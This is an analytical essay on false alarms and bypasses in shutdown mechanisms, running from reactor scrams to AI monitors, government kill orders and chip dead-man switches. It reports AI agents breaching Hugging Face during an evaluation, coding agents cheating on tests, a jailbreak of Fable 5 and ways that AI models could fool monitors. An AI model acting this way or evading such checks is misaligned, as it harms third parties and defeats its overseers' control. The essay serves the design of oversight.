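Even a short bypass can undo much of the benefit of an extra sensor. The one-out-of-two group in the table misses one real danger in 1,600. If operators bypass it for a total of one day a year, it misses about one in 300, because a danger has a 1 in 365 chance of arising during that time. Some bypasses also last longer than intended. The handbook by Hauge and colleagues lists safety functions left in override after maintenance as a typical operating error.

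Operators can easily give false trips too much weight, because they notice each one immediately. A dangerous fault in the safety system can stay hidden until a test or a real emergency reveals it. A manager who looks only at the past year's events will therefore see good reasons to make the system less sensitive, and may see none to make it more sensitive.

### The fall in reactor shutdowns

American nuclear reactors have an unusually long record of automatic shutdowns. A reactor trip, or scram, drives control rods into the core to stop the chain reaction. *1983 Reactor Trip Statistics* (Eisenhut, 1984), a US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) memorandum, reports 499 unplanned trips at 77 reactors in one year, or 6.5 per reactor.

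In most of these trips, the protection system responded as designed to a real disturbance in the plant, such as a failed pump. Equipment malfunctions alone caused 40% of the trips, and 18% of those were spurious, caused by unidentified electrical problems. Another 47% involved work by staff, and 27% of those were spurious, caused by mistakes in testing, maintenance or troubleshooting. Operators triggered the remaining 13% by hand. In total, about 20% of all trips were spurious, or 1.3 per reactor that year. Almost two thirds of the spurious trips came from people working on the plant, including some who were doing the testing that reveals hidden faults.

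The number of trips then fell steeply. Eisenhut's figures include 5.6 automatic trips per reactor in 1983. By 2007 there were about 50 trips among 104 reactors, or about one for every two, according to the NRC's *Fact Sheet on Plant Safety Performance After the TMI-2 Accident*. *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the U.S. Nuclear Industry* (2020), from the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, lists 285 unplanned trips in 1988, 90 in 1997 and 48 in 2019. The decline has since slowed. NukeWorker's *Operating Reactor Scrams*, an unofficial tally, gives an average of 41 a year over the last five full years.

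If a trip shuts down a 1,000-megawatt reactor for a day, the plant loses 24,000 megawatt-hours of output, worth nearly $1 million at an assumed price of $40 per megawatt-hour. This rough estimate of the trip's cost excludes repairs and any output lost while the reactor returns to full power.

In 1985 a joint industry body committed every American nuclear utility to cutting unplanned trips, as *Reducing boiling water reactor scram frequency* recounts, and owners of similar reactors began to compare data, trace root causes and share what they learned. *Reducing the frequency of scrams in US nuclear power plants* identifies the most frequent causes as the turbine-generators and the systems that return water to the reactor or steam generators, all outside the safety systems. Heltemes's *Trends and Patterns Report of Unplanned Reactor Trips*, an NRC study of trips in 1984, likewise concluded that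 fewer hardware failures, mainly in the non-nuclear part of the plant, would significantly reduce the number of trips. NEI gives part of the credit for the fall in trips to a campaign against "single point vulnerabilities", places where one failed part can shut down the reactor.

*Reducing scrams by modifying reactor setpoints for a Westinghouse four-loop plant* describes how engineers used calculations of heat and water flow to identify trip thresholds that a plant could relax or remove. Another approach is a milder response. Idaho National Laboratory's *Design to Achieve Fault Tolerance and Resilience* suggests that when a feedwater pump stops, the control system could automatically lower the reactor's power, which might make a full shutdown unnecessary.

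Fewer trips could also mean that the reactors had become less well protected. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations raised a related concern in a letter to the NRC, saying that public and regulatory emphasis on trip counts could lead operating staff into unsafe practices. The record suggests that this didn't happen on a large scale. The NRC recorded almost 2.5 significant safety events per reactor in 1985 and 0.1 in 2007. Part of that fall may reflect the smaller number of trips, since a shutdown with complications counts as a significant event, but degraded safety equipment and damaged fuel also count.

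The reactor data also support the concern about restarts. Eisenhut found that 16% of the 1983 trips happened below 5% of full power, and attributed them to the difficulty of controlling a plant during startup and perhaps to more frequent testing. Heltemes found that equipment failures and staff errors unrelated to the original cause of a trip complicated several recoveries.

### What carries over to AI triggers

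Voting should reduce false triggers from AI monitors too, but the calculation doesn't include repair time. A faulty pressure sensor stays faulty until someone repairs it, whereas a monitor's mistake may affect only one run. Suppose three monitors each flag 1% of harmless runs, and a company halts a run when at least two flag it. If the monitors' errors were independent, the company would halt 0.03% of harmless runs. If 20% of each monitor's false alarms were common to all three, it would halt 0.22%, and shared errors would cause more than 90% of those halts.

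Reactor operators made much of their progress by fixing whatever kept disturbing the reactor. An AI company could do the same. If its agents often set off a monitor by retrying blocked network requests, it could correct their instructions or permissions without changing the monitor's threshold. It could also borrow the requirement in IEC 61511 and decide before deployment how many false halts it will accept, then investigate the causes if there are more. It should keep a record of every bypass, including who will end it and when.

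Industrial failure rates don't carry over to AI detectors. Manufacturers sell the same pressure sensor for years and operators install it in large numbers, so its estimated failure rate, λ, is based on experience, though it is often too low. An AI detector's false-alarm rate depends on what the monitored agents are doing and can change when they get a new model, tool or task.

Failure rates are hard to estimate even for conventional software. Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, attribute 19 unexpected reactor trips between 2016 and 2023, about 5.6% of the total, to digital faults. They conclude that routine estimates of failure rates are still not possible from the existing records, which often omit how many devices were in use, for how long, and how often they had to act. In a broader set of industry reports,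 the cause was unknown for 61% of the software-related failures.

Reactors that had been in commercial operation for less than three years averaged 13 trips each in 1983, twice the overall rate, and Eisenhut found that trips generally became rarer as a plant aged. A company that replaces its AI models and monitors every few months may never gain enough experience with any one system to see a similar decline.

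A pressure threshold also has a physical meaning that a suspicion score lacks. If a pipe can withstand 48 bar, an engineer can calculate how far the threshold can be raised before the pipe is at risk. No comparable calculation shows whether an AI monitor can safely ignore scores below 75. The company has to test the monitor on known examples of dangerous behaviour, which may differ from the behaviour it eventually faces.

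The voting formulas assume random faults. This is reasonable for a pressure sensor, apart from deliberate attacks such as the Triton malware, which targeted a plant's safety controllers. An AI model trying to avoid detection, or a person trying to provoke a false halt, can look for inputs that make several monitors err at once. Once either finds such an input, β is effectively 100%, and two-out-of-three voting protects no better than a single monitor.

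## Alarms and orders that halt AI models and training runs

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed tripwires, which are diagnostic tests run on an AI system, possibly without its knowledge. If the tests show signs of dangerous activity, the system is shut down. He thought tripwires would be most useful during development, and doubted that one designed by humans would work against an AI much cleverer than its designers. Companies now put tripwires on single requests, evaluations and training runs, and in June 2026 a government order took two models out of use.

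### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

When one of OpenAI's classifiers flags a possible problem, a series of automated investigators reviews it, each using more computing power than the last. OpenAI said in August 2026 that they check the model's tool use, any available written reasoning and the full sequence of events for signs of unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. The most serious findings trigger a page to staff and start the 30-minute deadline for clearing the alert.

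According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company aims to send the alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting the activity, and the staff's own 30 minutes start only when that alert goes out. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after the first detection, even if everything works as planned.

The rule covers evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) when the model uses tools and is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the Hugging Face breach. The monitoring covers all tool use by Astra, a newer model that OpenAI thinks may have critical hacking abilities.

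OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing that a monitored workload uses, though the figure varies widely between workloads. Monitoring uses this extra computing whether or not an alarm sounds. A spokesperson said OpenAI will not pass the cost on to customers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The company has not said how much of its total computing it monitors.

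### When doubt means a pause

The rule puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the run to continue. Suppose, for example, that the monitor pages staff 100 times a year, with 5 true alarms and 95 false ones. Within 30 minutes, staff can show that 76 of the false alarms are false and 3 of the true ones are true. The other 21, of which 19 are false and 2 are true, remain in doubt.

| Rule | Needless halts | Dangerous runs halted |
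|---|---|---|
| Halt only if staff can show that the danger is real | 0 | 3 of 5 |
| Halt unless staff can show that the alarm is false | 19 | 5 of 5 |
| Halt automatically at every alarm | 95 | 5 of 5, up to 30 minutes sooner |

Moving from the first rule to the second adds 19 needless pauses and stops two more dangerous runs. By the threshold formula, the change is worthwhile if a dangerous run does more than 9.5 times as much harm as a needless pause. That condition seems easy to meet when the pause lasts a few hours and the danger is a break-in at another company.

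The third rule matches OpenAI's stated end goal for severe cases, "fully autonomous shutdown procedures". In the example, automation adds 76 needless halts without stopping any more dangerous runs, so its value depends on how much harm a run can do in the last half-hour. The agents in July spent days working through Hugging Face's systems, so halting them 30 minutes sooner would have mattered little, though it could matter a great deal with faster agents.

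Automation would also remove a weakness in the current rule. As OpenAI describes the rule, people carry out the pause, so the run would continue if nobody answered the page. The research team, whose work the pause would stop, also helps decide whether the alarm is false.

OpenAI also acted on uncertain evidence that summer, on a larger scale. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its defences, because preliminary evidence suggested that Astra might reach the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its internal safety policy. Its largest planned run was still on hold in mid-August. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reports that the policy had committed the company to pausing at that level, and that it had never before paused development over safety. Unlike the 30-minute rule, which responds to a model's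 actions, this tripwire responded to a model's possible capabilities.

A strict burden of proof does not help with dangers that raise no alarm. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested its monitors on 40 simulated attacks, ten times each. According to Axios, the monitors caught 8 of the attacks every time, 12 some of the time, and 20 never. Running the same monitor again would help with the 12 but probably not with the 20.

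### The alert of 27 June

On 27 June 2026, two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity, and responders traced it to AI agents. The on-call staff decided that the evaluation could continue, Axios reports. On 11 July, agents ran their first commands on Hugging Face's machines.

The decision is easier to understand given that OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills around that time. In such tests, attacking software is the assigned task, so legitimate work could set off a security alarm, much as a welder's torch can set off a flame detector. Tracing the activity to agents under test showed where it came from but not whether the agents were staying inside the test, though it may have sounded like an explanation.

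The new rule might have led to a different decision. The activity that the tool flagged was real, so staff could not have shown that the alert was false. They would have had to pause the evaluation if the alert counted as top priority. It might not have counted, because the monitors that now set off the pages, which read models' reasoning, did not run on these evaluations.

A pause might not have been enough either. In early July, heavy activity by the agents brought down one of OpenAI's internal services. The security team opened an incident, fixed the known weaknesses and rebuilt the service before the evaluations resumed. Another team had seen an agent's unauthorised activity in late May, but OpenAI says the leaders of the July response did not know how significant it was. The company therefore restarted the tests, before the breach, without understanding what the agents had been doing.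 It has since been writing clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

According to OpenAI, its current monitoring system would have paged the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face. This test favours the system, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the breach to improve its monitors. The test also doesn't measure false alarms. A monitor that paged staff about every hacking evaluation would have passed too, and OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate in either of its August announcements.

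### Sending a request to a weaker model

Safeguards on individual requests make so many decisions that each mistake must do little harm. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, then the most capable model it had made generally available, with classifiers that screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing one. When a classifier fires, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice.

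A false trigger then gives the user only a somewhat worse answer, so acting can be worthwhile even when the chance of danger is tiny. Anthropic deliberately takes advantage of this by blocking a "safety margin" of requests that it considers probably harmless, to be surer of catching the harmful ones that resemble them (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). According to a later Anthropic post, the classifiers stop a large fraction of borderline work, such as scanning publicly accessible systems or looking for flaws that other tools can already find. They sometimes stop ordinary debugging as well, which Anthropic does not intend.

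At launch, Anthropic said that the classifiers triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and false triggers, but if few users are attackers, nearly all the triggers are false, and the rate of false triggers per session is close to the overall rate. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw a switch to the weaker model on roughly 8% of the tasks in its index of ten benchmarks. Practically all of those were false triggers, because an evaluator running a benchmark isn't attempting an attack.

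Both averages hide large differences between users. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biology student would have got the weaker model for nearly every biology question, while a translator might never have noticed the safeguard. The company says it knew this would frustrate legitimate users, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

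In August, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier on more detailed rules, and biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests, according to *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The company says the new version still generally triggers on harmful requests and on "dual-use" ones, which could serve either medicine or weapons. If so, no more than about 15% of the earlier fallbacks involved requests that Anthropic still wanted to block. Even after the change, the company did not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development.

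The same trigger could have harsher effects for programmers whose software called Fable 5 directly. Unless they had enabled the fallback, a flagged request was refused, which could effectively halt an agent in the middle of a long job.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June, three days after the launch, Anthropic received an export-control order from the US government. It required the company to deny every foreign national access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that Anthropic had released only to selected partners. The order applied inside the United States and abroad, and covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Because it took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, Anthropic cut off access for everyone, including Americans.

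The order's effect was much broader than its terms, because a safeguard can only be as selective as the information it acts on. A nationality check set up in advance would have kept the models available to Americans, but it would have required Anthropic to collect proof of citizenship from its users.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, called the order "a misunderstanding". According to Anthropic, the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company understood that officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way of prompting Fable 5 that bypasses its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had reported getting the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on other models. Several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8 and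 OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the exploit code.

The administration said it acted on national security grounds because it feared that hostile actors could bypass the safeguards and misuse the models (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*). An official told Axios that the government stepped in after another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, according to RedState's *Trump Administration Slaps Export Controls on Anthropic's Two Newest AI Models* (2026). Bove also mentions a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive had resisted requests to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

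There is a reasonable case for the order even if the Amazon report was less alarming than it first seemed. Anthropic had said the underlying model was too dangerous for general release without strong safeguards, so a credible report of a way around them cast doubt on the whole release. Peter Girnus, a security researcher quoted in Kahn (2026), *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, argued that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, a government will eventually believe it. The government could also restore access once it knew more, and it had done so three weeks later.

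Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a model available to hundreds of millions of people, and that the same standard would stop almost every new release in the industry. It suspects that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks. If so, people could find jailbreaks in nearly every model, dangerous or not, and by Bayes' rule finding one would barely change the probability that a model is dangerous. The government could answer that a jailbreak matters more when the safeguards restrict greater abilities, which is why Anthropic's tests on weaker models are central to the dispute.

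Kahn reports that some observers suspected the order was meant to punish Anthropic for refusing the Pentagon's contract terms earlier in the year.

Whether this was a false trigger depends on the danger that the order was meant to prevent. If the concern was any way around Fable 5's safeguards, the trigger was not false, because both sides agree that one existed. If the concern was that foreign attackers would gain abilities they couldn't get elsewhere, Anthropic's tests suggest that the trigger was false, though the company was not a neutral tester. The order's wording might help to settle this, but the government had not published it when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) examined the case.

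On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a group of US organisations. It lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the order. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had used the time to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests. *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026), a comment from the London policy institute Chatham House, called the administration's approach volatile and damaging to global AI governance.

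In response to the order, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

The company is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a five-level severity scale for jailbreaks, so that developers and governments can agree on when to act. A jailbreak's level depends on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it requires and how easily others could find it. A jailbreak that adds nothing to existing tools gets the lowest level, regardless of the other factors.

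One of Anthropic's examples is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model discover the flaw before anyone knew about it would have scored well above zero, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. Reviewers may raise a jailbreak's level if they think the scoring understates the risk, but may not lower it. Going by Anthropic's account, the jailbreak in the Amazon report would presumably have scored at or near the bottom, so governments may want a say in the scale before they rely on it.

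### The AI Kill Switch Act

In its June statement, Anthropic accepted that a government should be able to block unsafe deployments if the law sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a US House bill, proposes one such process. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9917. At the end of November it was still in the Homeland Security Committee, and Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before new members take their seats in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

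The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing at market prices, if a company offers them to others and earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Such a company would have to keep the ability to stop the system from running, cut off users, suspend particular accounts and shut the system down completely. It would have 15 days to report a "covered incident" to the Department of Homeland Security. There are four kinds:

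- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of economic damage
- concealment by the system of an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

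Only the second kind requires harm. The sponsors describe the shutdown power as a response to systems that "can cause catastrophic harm" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). Read literally, though, the fourth kind could include a coding agent that cheats on its tests to make its work look finished. OpenAI says current frontier models do cheat this way, so covered incidents could be common, and the department would have to decide which ones deserved an order.

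The list is otherwise narrow. It leaves out anything that happens during structured testing, and the bill applies only to systems that a company offers to others. The Hugging Face breach, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced their bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so it might well have fallen outside the law. It is also unclear whether a jailbreak like the one in June would count, because a jailbroken model breaks its developer's rules at a user's request.

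Under the bill, the department must consider requiring graduated responses to a credible risk when it writes the detailed rules, but it does not have to require them. The responses start with slowing the system down or limiting access to it, then move to disabling one of its abilities, suspending it and shutting it down. Another option is to move the people who depend on the system to a backup or an earlier version. The department must also consider whether a measure could disrupt critical infrastructure.

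An emergency order has a stricter condition. The Secretary of Homeland Security must determine, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident has already occurred. The action must be proportionate to how serious and immediate the incident is. A warning sign alone would not be enough, which should reduce mistaken orders, but for the second kind of incident the order can come only after the deaths or damage.

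After an order, the company must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its telemetry as evidence for anyone who later has to judge what happened. It must also notify users as far as practicable and confirm that it has complied, and the department then verifies this. The Secretary must report to Congress on the incident and the reasons for the order.

The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force during the review. The Secretary then has five days to decide, and under the bill a request left undecided after that counts as refused. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order, but the bill sets no deadline for the court's ruling. As with OpenAI's rule, the system stays off while there is doubt. But OpenAI's staff have a reason to resolve the doubt quickly, because their own work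 is waiting, whereas the department could let the five days run out without answering.

A company could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day for violating the law's ordinary requirements and up to $20 million a day for violating its emergency provisions.

### Who pays for a mistaken order

The bill does not provide compensation, so the company and its customers would bear the cost of a mistaken order. A company that earned $500 million a year from its system, the minimum the bill covers, would lose about $1.4 million in revenue per day of complete shutdown. If it used the full 48 hours to petition and the Secretary took the full five days, it would lose almost $10 million before it had an answer. A stoppage as long as the one in June would cost it about $26 million.

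A company of that size would have a strong financial reason to obey, because the maximum penalty is more than ten times its daily revenue. The largest developers might not, because $20 million a day is $7.3 billion a year, and a company that earned more than that from a single system would lose more by shutting it down than by paying the fine. The bill also lets the Attorney General take a company to court, which may be the more effective threat in such a case.

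Customers would get only a notice, and only if practicable. In June their losses were probably smaller than they might have been, because few businesses could have come to depend on Fable 5 in the three days it had been available, and Anthropic's other models kept working. A sudden withdrawal would do much more damage to a hospital or bank that had used the model in its daily work for a year. Moving users to an earlier version would help them most, but only if the company had kept that version ready to run.

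Who bears the losses can also affect how readily people order a shutdown. An official who orders a needless one does not bear the losses from it, but would get much of the blame for a disaster that followed a decision not to act. This gives the official an incentive to order shutdowns at a lower probability of danger than the threshold formula gives, although pressure from a powerful company could have the opposite effect. OpenAI's on-call staff were in the opposite position on 27 June, because stopping the evaluation would have delayed their own company's work, while much of the harm from letting it continue fell on Hugging Face.

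Compensation would give the government a reason to consider what its mistakes cost. It might also make officials hesitate in a real emergency, and taxpayers would be insuring AI companies against losses from suspicions raised by their own products. A narrower rule could require payment only when a later review found that the evidence available at the time did not justify the order. Reviewers would need the department's records as well as the company's telemetry, but the bill requires only the company to preserve evidence.

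## Dead-man switches and usage counters on AI chips

A shutdown order works only if whoever controls the machines obeys it. A smuggler who has taken a rack of AI chips to another country won't obey it, and the government may not know where the chips are. A dead-man switch can still stop the chips because they need outside authorisation to keep working. If the smuggler isolates them from outside signals, they lose that authorisation.

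### How Petrie's off-switch works

Petrie calls the thousands of small circuits in his design security blocks. Each block controls a simple operation that the chip can't do without, such as adding numbers or routing data. All the blocks go through the same cycle:

1. When the chip powers on, the block sets its usage allowance to zero and generates a random 128-bit number.
2. The block sends this number out, probably through the chip's owner, to an authoriser such as a national regulator.
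3. If the authoriser approves, it uses a secret key to sign a licence for that exact number and sends the licence back.
4. The block checks the signature against a public key built permanently into the circuit. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation that the block performs subtracts one from the allowance.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its part of the work, and the chip can no longer compute properly.

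The random number prevents anyone from using a licence twice, because it will almost certainly never come up again. The public key can check signatures but can't create them, so a thief who takes the chip apart won't find a key for signing new licences.

A block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion, so 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5% of it. The large number is for security. A skilled attacker might be able to defeat one block, but would have to defeat thousands on every chip without damaging the working parts beside them.

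A valid licence doesn't prove that the chip is where it should be. If a smuggler passes a chip's random numbers to an owner who seems honest, the authoriser may sign them, and the owner can send the licences back to the smuggler. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security, says that on-chip controls would also need a way to track who owns each chip, and some inspections.

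### One faulty block can stop a chip

The chip works only if all of its blocks work. Under the voting formulas for industrial sensors, it is a one-out-of-10,000 system, so its rate of false locks is 10,000 times that of a single block.

Nobody has measured how often these blocks lock by mistake. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) classes hardware off-switches as technically plausible but without working prototypes. Suppose each chip has 10,000 blocks, and each block locks by mistake once in a billion hours. One chip would then have a false lock about every 11 years, but a fleet of 100,000 chips would have about one an hour. Each false lock would stop a training run that needed every chip.

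If the faults were permanent, about 35% of the chips would fail within five years. If each chip had enough spare circuits to keep working with up to three locked blocks, only about 0.1% would fail in that time. An attacker would then have to defeat 9,997 blocks instead of 10,000, which is hardly any easier.

A rate of one random hardware fault in a billion hours is probably too pessimistic. The blocks make up one two-hundredth of the chip. If the rest failed as often for its size, the chip would break down about every three weeks, too often for anyone to buy it.

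Design flaws are a bigger worry because they can affect every chip at once. Petrie recommends putting several independently designed types of block on each chip, so that an attacker who finds a flaw in one type still can't unlock the chip. But this variety makes false locks more likely, because the chip needs every type to work and each new type can have its own bugs. His voltage-attack detectors could also cause false locks, since an ordinary disturbance in the power supply might set off thousands of them together.

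He acknowledges that flawed blocks could prevent legitimate use, but expects the methods chipmakers already use to check other circuits to reduce the risk. That seems reasonable for the circuits themselves, but those methods can't guarantee that licences will arrive.

### When licences stop arriving

During a network outage, a chip can keep working until its allowance runs out. If the whole fleet renews at midnight and every chip is equally busy, all the chips will run out at about the same time. Staggering the renewals would spread out the lockouts, but this is little help to a training run that needs every chip. Renewing while each chip still has plenty of allowance left is safer.

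The owner can also make an allowance last longer by doing less work, because Petrie's counter goes down with operations rather than time. During an outage, the owner could pause unimportant jobs and save the allowances of the chips running them. This wouldn't work with a counter that runs on clock ticks, as in the 2024 design for enforcing export controls, if the clock kept ticking while the chip was idle.

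The fault may also lie with the authoriser, in which case every fleet that it serves is at risk. In one of his calculations, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day. That comes to 2 billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. A software error or an expired certificate at the authoriser could stop them all. (So could an attacker.)

A power cut resets the allowance to zero, even if the chip received a month's licence the day before. The chip then needs a working connection to get a new licence as soon as it restarts. Storing spare licences doesn't help, because the block generates a new random number at each restart and accepts only a licence for that number.

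This also complicates Petrie's fallback of carrying licences by hand on storage devices. Someone would have to take the new numbers to the authoriser and bring the licences back. The chips would have to stay powered on throughout, because a second power cut would make the licences useless.

A storm or flood can cut a site's power and network together, which can make lockouts far more frequent. Suppose a site loses power once a year and its network is down 0.1% of the time. The network would be down during a restart, locking out the fleet, about once in 1,000 years if the two failures were independent. If one power cut in ten also took out the network, that would happen about once in 10 years. Shared causes have the same effect on industrial sensors.

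Restarting can be slow even when the network works. With 10,000 blocks on each of 100,000 chips, the authoriser has to sign a billion licences. At 100,000 signatures a second, that would take almost three hours.

A thief usually has to unplug a chip to take it away, so resetting the allowance when the power is cut locks the stolen chip. If the allowance survived a power cut, honest owners would not be locked out by power cuts, but a thief could use whatever allowance was left.

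Stored licences involve a similar trade-off. The survey *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes licences that carry serial numbers instead of answering a random number. The chip rejects any serial number lower than the last one it used. An owner could keep a few of these licences for emergencies, but a thief might take them along with the chip.

Petrie also describes blocks that use a counter instead of random numbers. Each licence permanently changes one bit of memory, and he suggests 2,000 bits for five years of daily licences. Daily renewal alone would use 1,825 bits, leaving 175. If every restart needed an extra licence, those would cover about three restarts a month. A chip that restarted more often would run out of bits before the five years were up and could never accept another licence.

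### How long a licence should last

A longer licence lets honest owners get through longer outages, but it also gives a thief more time. In Petrie's design, the extra time matters mainly when someone takes control of chips without cutting their power, for instance by seizing a data centre, or when an owner stops following the rules.

In an example with invented figures, a fleet of 100,000 chips works constantly, and each chip costs $2 an hour to rent. The chips renew their licences when half of their allowance is left, which restores it in full. Outages long enough to lock the fleet happen once in 2 years with daily licences, once in 20 years with weekly ones and once in 200 years with monthly ones. Each lockout idles the fleet for a day, at a cost of $4.8 million. Once a decade, someone seizes 10,000 running chips with a full allowance.

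| Licence | Outage that every chip survives | Longest a seized chip can run | Average yearly cost of lockouts | Average yearly value of seized computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily | 12 hours | 1 day | $2.4 million | $48,000 |
| Weekly | 3.5 days | 7 days | $240,000 | $336,000 |
| Monthly | 15 days | 30 days | $24,000 | $1.44 million |

Weekly licences have the lowest total cost in the table, at $576,000 a year, but that total includes seized computing only at its rental price. The harm could be far greater if someone used the computing to develop a weapon. Daily licences become the better choice once the harm exceeds 7.5 times the rental price.

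Petrie suggests licences lasting a few days to cope with outages, but some of his blocks would need longer ones. These blocks share a list of 10,000 secret bits with the authoriser instead of using cryptography, and each licence reveals 50 of the bits. Monthly licences, plus some for restarts, would reveal at most half the list over five years, but daily licences could reveal almost all of it within a couple of years. Frequent restarts would also use up the list faster.

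### One lock or thousands

The other proposals differ in how many parts can lock the chip and in what happens when a licence runs out. The CNAS report suggests a single hardened security module on each chip, with a licence that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. The module would also block the chip if its firmware (built-in software) was out of date. This would force owners to fix known security flaws, but a faulty update could stop chips with valid licences.

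Ansari compares three ways to meter a chip's use. Petrie's design has the advantage of using many blocks, but they are exposed across the chip's surface. FlexHEG uses one separate processor inside a tamper-proof enclosure, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. The cheapest option is to adapt the performance counters that chips already have. Ansari considers these the weakest against attackers, because they were designed for debugging and ordinary firmware can access them. He suggests using the existing counters where companies cooperate and enclosed processors for international agreements.

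Petrie's comparison mostly concerns attackers. For random false locks, a single processor has a large advantage, since it could fail up to 10,000 times as often as one of his blocks before it stopped more chips than the blocks would. But it also does much more than a block, so it could have more bugs.

When a license expires, Petrie's blocks halt the chip. According to Ansari, the RAND Corporation, a research institute, has described a scheme that instead slows an unlicensed chip to 1% of its normal performance. A thief with 10,000 chips would then have the equivalent of 100 at full speed. An honest owner could still run diagnostics and perhaps save unfinished work. If the lock slowed data transfers, a one-minute save could take 100 minutes, but if it slowed only arithmetic, the save might take little longer than usual.

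*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* leaves open how much computing work each licence should allow and whether authorities could verify licences for hundreds of thousands of chips. It warns that even rare false alerts, such as those from tamper-detecting enclosures, could cause serious problems in a cluster of thousands of chips. Chipmakers and their customers would therefore want evidence of high reliability before adopting such mechanisms.

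### Dead-man devices on trains

Railways have used dead-man devices far longer, so there is some evidence of how they fail. Early ones required the driver to keep a handle pressed down. A dead body or any heavy object could keep it pressed, so the German Federal Railway adopted a device called SIFA, which also requires the driver to let go regularly.

*The SIFA Train Function Safety Circuit* (Peter, Fuchs and colleagues, 1983) describes a dead-man switch for train drivers. The driver holds down a pedal or button and has to release it briefly at least every 35 seconds. If the driver keeps holding it down, a lamp lights after 30 seconds, a horn sounds after 32.5, and the train brakes automatically after 35. The train also brakes if the driver releases the control for more than five seconds.

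An earlier survey of a very large sample of drivers found that warnings were infrequent in everyday work and forced stops were "extremely rare", though Peter and colleagues give no rate. They also interviewed about 50 drivers, who said most forced stops happened during slow driving and shunting, when it is harder to attend to the device. Many of these stops were presumably false triggers, since a driver busy moving wagons around a yard is more likely to be distracted than asleep.

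The device was much worse at detecting drowsiness. Drivers told the researchers that operating it had become automatic, and some described colleagues who snored with their eyes closed and still worked the pedal a few times before the horn sounded. The researchers also recorded people's brain activity while they operated a SIFA pedal in a dark, silent room. The participants drifted into light sleep, woke briefly to release the pedal, and drifted off again, without ever triggering the brakes. Fruhstorfer, Langanke and colleagues (1977), in *Neurophysiological Vigilance Indicators and Operational Analysis of a Train Vigilance Monitoring Device*, had already found that drivers developed a rhythm that let them operate such a device correctly even when barely alert.

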